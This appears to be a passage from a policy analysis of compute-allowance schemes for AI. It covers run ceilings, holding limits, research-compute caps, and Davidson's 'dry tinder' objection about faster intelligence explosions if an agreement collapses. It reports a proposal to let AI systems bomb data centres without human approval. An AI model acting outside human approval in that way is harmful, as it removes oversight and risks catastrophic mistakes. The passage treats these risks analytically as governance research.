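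Nobody has a reliable estimate of β. The calculation also assumes that companies keep their discoveries secret and that staff never take them to a rival. The gap would disappear if companies shared every discovery, but otherwise algorithmic progress may weaken the ceiling fastest for the company with the most compute.

AI systems that do research could strengthen this advantage. According to IFP, Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. This was a single project, and Anthropic reported the result itself. IFP also cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which AI takes over more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

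It is less clear that automation has already made AI improve faster. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its Mythos models started a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP thinks even full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress. But if research becomes mostly a matter of running AI models, a company will be able to add AI researchers by buying allowances.

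#### More copies

The number of copies a company can run is easy to estimate. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If the leader in the example uses another tenth of its allowance to run this model, it can generate 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens a year. An AI agent that continuously writes 50 tokens a second produces about 1.6 × 10⁹ tokens a year, so the leader could run 1.9 million agents. Each smaller company could run about 160,000.

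Twelve times as many agents will do less than twelve times as much useful research if they duplicate each other's work or wait for the same experiments. But they could do close to twelve times as much of any work that divides easily, such as searching software for weaknesses or writing to individual voters.

#### More reasoning per task

A company can also use its compute to let a model work longer on a problem or attempt it many times, instead of running more copies. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer. A small company with enough compute for 12 attempts has a 22% chance of at least one success, while the leader, using the same model for 144 attempts, has a 95% chance.

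Most cases are less favourable to the leader than this one, because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons and many problems have no automatic check. Where checks exist, as in mathematics and programming, the leader can also train its next model on the successful attempts. The counting rule can prevent part of this by including privately generated data in the size of a run, but it doesn't affect how the leader uses the answers themselves.

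#### Models kept inside the company

A leader may also refuse to sell access to its best model. IFP warns that a company whose automated research moves quickly could have much stronger models internally than the public can use, and could gain economic power or an advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. It calls these risks speculative. A run ceiling would limit the gap somewhat, because the secret model would also have to be trained within the ceiling. But outsiders couldn't tell from the ceiling how good the company's secret algorithms were.

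A ceiling would still slow the concentration of power. The leader in the example could no longer go from an ordinary model to one trained with twelve times a rival's compute in a single run. It would have to build its lead through experiments, which take time and may fail. That would give rivals a better chance to copy its methods and governments more time to respond. The delay has some value, but a company that kept most of the world's compute for ten years could still end up far ahead.

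### Growing compute behind a ceiling

The growing stock of chips could become more dangerous if the agreement collapsed. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes this objection to the AI Futures Project's plan in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the chips to large structures that a city builds out of dry wood after stopping a fire at its gates. If the fire gets in after all, it will spread much faster than it would have before.

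His worry is about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the software of their successors, which then improve the next ones even faster. The plan holds back software from about 2030 but lets compute grow. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute grows by a factor of *C*, the speed therefore grows by

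5^(log₁₀ *C*), or about *C*^0.7.

| Year the deal breaks down | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 times | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 times | 14 hours |

Companies would have to publish new algorithms, including those the Consortium considered too dangerous to use. This makes the problem worse, because a country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. By the late 2030s, many companies and countries would have enough compute and knowledge to try this.

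Davidson thinks the deal would become less stable, because a government that feared a rival's secret project might start its own to avoid falling behind. If the deal broke down, the race would also be more dangerous than if nobody had signed it. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been anyway. For someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one adds little risk. The extra compute would do more harm if a compute shortage would otherwise have prevented an explosion.

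The two-part design has the same weakness if the total allowance grows but the run ceiling stays fixed. The leader in the example has enough compute for a run 60 times the size of the ceiling. If its allowance doubled every year, the factor would be 1,920 after five years. A government could reduce this danger by limiting the growth of *A*, or by letting *R* rise with it, though that would allow larger runs. It would also have to limit the number of chips, because a company that kept to its allowance by leaving chips idle could still switch them on if the agreement collapsed.

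#### The authors' answer

The AI Futures Project expected this objection and wants to make the build-up of compute reversible. In the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that if it can't be reversed, a renewed race might start with ten or a hundred times as much compute. The plan therefore calls for destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* mentions kill switches controlled by the rival country.

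In the version Davidson describes, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If either country broke the deal, the other could stop sending messages and destroy the data centres.

Davidson doubts that this would work quickly enough. If an explosion took only days, detecting it a few days late could leave no time to stop it, and the country responsible might copy its model elsewhere before the attack. Governments might also decide against attacking. If China attacked, for example, it would lose its own data centres in the American response, along with the chip factories and robots that by then made up much of its economy. It could avoid that loss by joining the race instead. Davidson suggests governments might give reliable AI systems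 the power to bomb data centres without human approval, which would be dangerous if the systems made a mistake.

The destruction would also concentrate compute again. According to Davidson, in 2040 the plan gives the United States 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and other countries 45%. Each side keeps some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal. If only those chips survived, the United States would have 80%, China 8% and everyone else 12%. China would therefore lose much of its new share by carrying out the threat.

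#### How bad a faster race would be

There are reasons to doubt the highest figures. A reader replying to a copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that research involves waiting. If it takes a week to see the result of an experiment, more compute won't produce the result on the first day. Suppose extra compute makes 90% of the work 600 times faster and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Research as a whole then becomes

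1/(0.1 + 0.9/600) ≈ 9.9 times as fast.

Even if only 1% of the work were unaffected, the total gain would be 86-fold rather than 600-fold. The AI Futures Project's estimate assumes that speed rises less than compute does, so it may include some of this waiting. But speed seems unlikely to keep rising fivefold with each tenfold increase in compute all the way to 10,000 times as much compute.

Speed may also matter less than what researchers know when the race resumes. If they spent ten years learning how to make AI systems reliable, a fast race in 2040 could be safer than a slow one in 2030. Governments and AI systems might also choose not to race as fast as they could. I don't expect either possibility to remove the danger, because the race would start when governments trusted each other least. But they make the net effect of the extra compute hard to judge.

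Davidson would first stop hardware growth and let software improve slowly. He accepts that this has serious drawbacks, because larger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in numbers people can't interpret, and better software could leak to secret projects. His main reason is that governments could add compute later if necessary but would find it very hard to destroy data centres and factories once companies depended on them. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who worked on the scenario prefers a similar variant and thinks tight limits on compute could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases.

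Waiting is also dangerous because it gives secret projects more time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In the running example, 1.5% of the world total is enough for one and a half runs at the ceiling every year. A very long agreement would also allow time for better chips and algorithms, which would make secret projects easier.

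### Rules that could spread compute more widely

#### A holding limit

The direct remedy for one company owning most of the compute is a limit on its holdings. California's carbon market has one. With an annual budget of *Q* allowances, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, the holding limit is

0.1 × 25 million + 0.025 × (*Q* − 25 million).

For a budget of 300 million, this gives 2.5 million plus 6.875 million, or 9.375 million allowances, which is 3.1% of the budget. For a budget of 100 million, the limit would be 4.375 million, or 4.4%. As the budget grows, the limit's share of it falls toward 2.5%.

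California's rules treat companies under common control as one holder for this purpose. They include an exemption for large emitters, which may need more than 3% of the allowances to cover their own emissions. An emitter can keep extra allowances, up to an amount based on its emissions, in an account it can use only for compliance, and it can't withdraw them to sell. These rules mainly prevent a company from hoarding allowances to control the price, and do little to limit how much a large refinery may emit. The state has since extended and revised the programme, so some details may have changed.

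A compute authority would have to decide whether to copy the exemption. With the exemption, the leader in the example could keep its 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP as long as it planned to use them. Without it, a limit of 3% would allow each company 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for three runs at the ceiling and nothing else. At least 34 companies would be needed to use the total. A limit of 20% would let the leader keep 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the smaller companies bought the rest in equal parts, each would have 10²⁷, and the leader would have twice as much as each of them instead of twelve times as much.

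The table uses the two-holder model to roughly estimate the cost of adding a limit on the leader's holdings to the run ceiling of 30.

| Holding limit | Leader's allowances | Gain from trade | Share of the gain under the run ceiling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 0.41 | 100% |
| 60 | 60 | 0.36 | 90% |
| 55 | 55 | 0.24 | 58% |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

A limit just below what the leader wants costs little, because the leader loses only the allowances it values least. The cost rises quickly as the limit tightens. At a limit of 50, nobody trades, because the leader already has the maximum. In practice, the cost would depend on how many customers the leader had to turn away and whether they could get a similar service elsewhere. The limit also needs a good test of who controls a company, since owners in the Alaskan fisheries found ways around their caps.

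#### A limit on full-size runs

An authority could instead limit how many runs at the ceiling each company may do. Suppose there are places for six such runs a year. The leader values its successive runs at 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4, and a follower values its own at 7, 5 and 3. Without a company limit, the leader buys four places and the follower two, for a total value of 48. A limit of three each reduces the total to 45, because the follower's third run replaces the leader's more valuable fourth. A limit of two each leaves two places unused and reduces the total to 34.

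Companies would try to avoid the count by doing runs slightly below the ceiling. Giving each company a compute budget for all runs above, say, a tenth of *R* would work better. The leader could then split its budget into six runs of one size or twelve of half that size, but it would gain no compute by doing so. Authorities would already need a register of large runs to enforce the ceiling, so this rule would add little to the cost of inspection. It would prevent one company from training dozens of specialised models and combining them, but experiments and inference would remain unlimited.

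#### A reserve for smaller holders

Governments could also reserve part of the total for small holders. Bornstein and Bedi hope these holders will earn money by selling allowances, but any that did would have less compute for their own research. A reserve they couldn't sell would guarantee them access.

If the reserve were 10% of the total in the example, it would hold 10²⁷ FLOP. Five hundred universities could each have 2 × 10²⁴, a fiftieth of what one run at the ceiling requires. If they formed ten groups of fifty, each group could do one run at the ceiling but nothing else. Spreading allowances widely therefore does little to create rivals at the frontier unless holders can pool them.

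In the two-holder model, reserving 40 allowances for the follower loses about a tenth of the gain from trade, the same as limiting the leader to 60. The loss would be larger if small holders couldn't find the money, chips or staff to use their share. The authority could reduce the waste by releasing unused allowances late in the year, though companies can't easily plan a large run around compute that might not become available.

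#### A limit on research compute

Rodriguez and Cox mention a different rule, which would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research and development. This would restrict the use of compute that gives a large holder its longest-lasting advantage. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative disclosure, research that makes models more capable takes 64% of compute, so a company like that would have to cut that share by more than two thirds.

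A percentage limit would slow every company down but leave their relative positions unchanged. The leader in the example could use 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for research, still twelve times the 10²⁶ available to each smaller company. An absolute limit of, say, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP per company would reduce the ratio to three without affecting the leader's service to customers. The drawback would be slower progress, including in medicine or safety if the rule covered that research. IFP proposes a more cautious version, in which governments first identify the automated research most likely to do serious harm and then encourage companies to move resources from it to applications, inference and safety work.

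Enforcement would be difficult because inspectors would have to know who was using a model and for what. This raises a privacy problem that a limit on FLOP avoids. A company could also sell its model to a subsidiary and call the subsidiary a customer.

#### Published research

Publishing algorithms would remove much of the advantage that a large holder gains from experiments. The AI Futures Project relies on publication to help other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. Astral Codex Ten adds that the United States and China would raise the ceiling on capability at the same rate, and that people everywhere would have access to the resulting models. An AI Futures Project member who co-wrote the plan argues in a reply to a critic that spreading frontier AI across more companies and countries would make it harder for governments and companies to abuse their power.

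Requiring companies to publish their discoveries weakens their incentive to invent. Suppose a discovery costs 10 to make and is worth 15 to a company that keeps it secret. If the company has to publish it, rivals copy it, and the discovery is worth 25 to everyone together but only 4 to the company. The company then won't fund the research, so it won't happen unless governments pay for it. The AI Futures Project wants less algorithmic progress, so for its purposes this is partly an advantage. A country that wanted the ceiling to limit only the largest runs might see it as a serious loss.

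Publication also gives secret projects the same methods and increases the number of groups that could dangerously break the agreement. If each group independently has a 2% chance of doing so in a given period, the chance that at least one does is 6% with three groups and 33% with twenty. A government would therefore want fewer groups at the frontier if it worried more about a secret race than about a private monopoly.

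A narrower rule might avoid some of this. The AI Futures Project recommends, as a near-term policy, limiting how far a company's internal models can exceed those it offers to others. Customers would get access to the best model without receiving its weights or the method behind it. The company would still have more compute to run the model than its customers, so the rule would work best with a holding limit. The rule could also push companies to release a model before they had finished testing it, unless the authority let them delay release on the condition that they also kept the model out of their own research.
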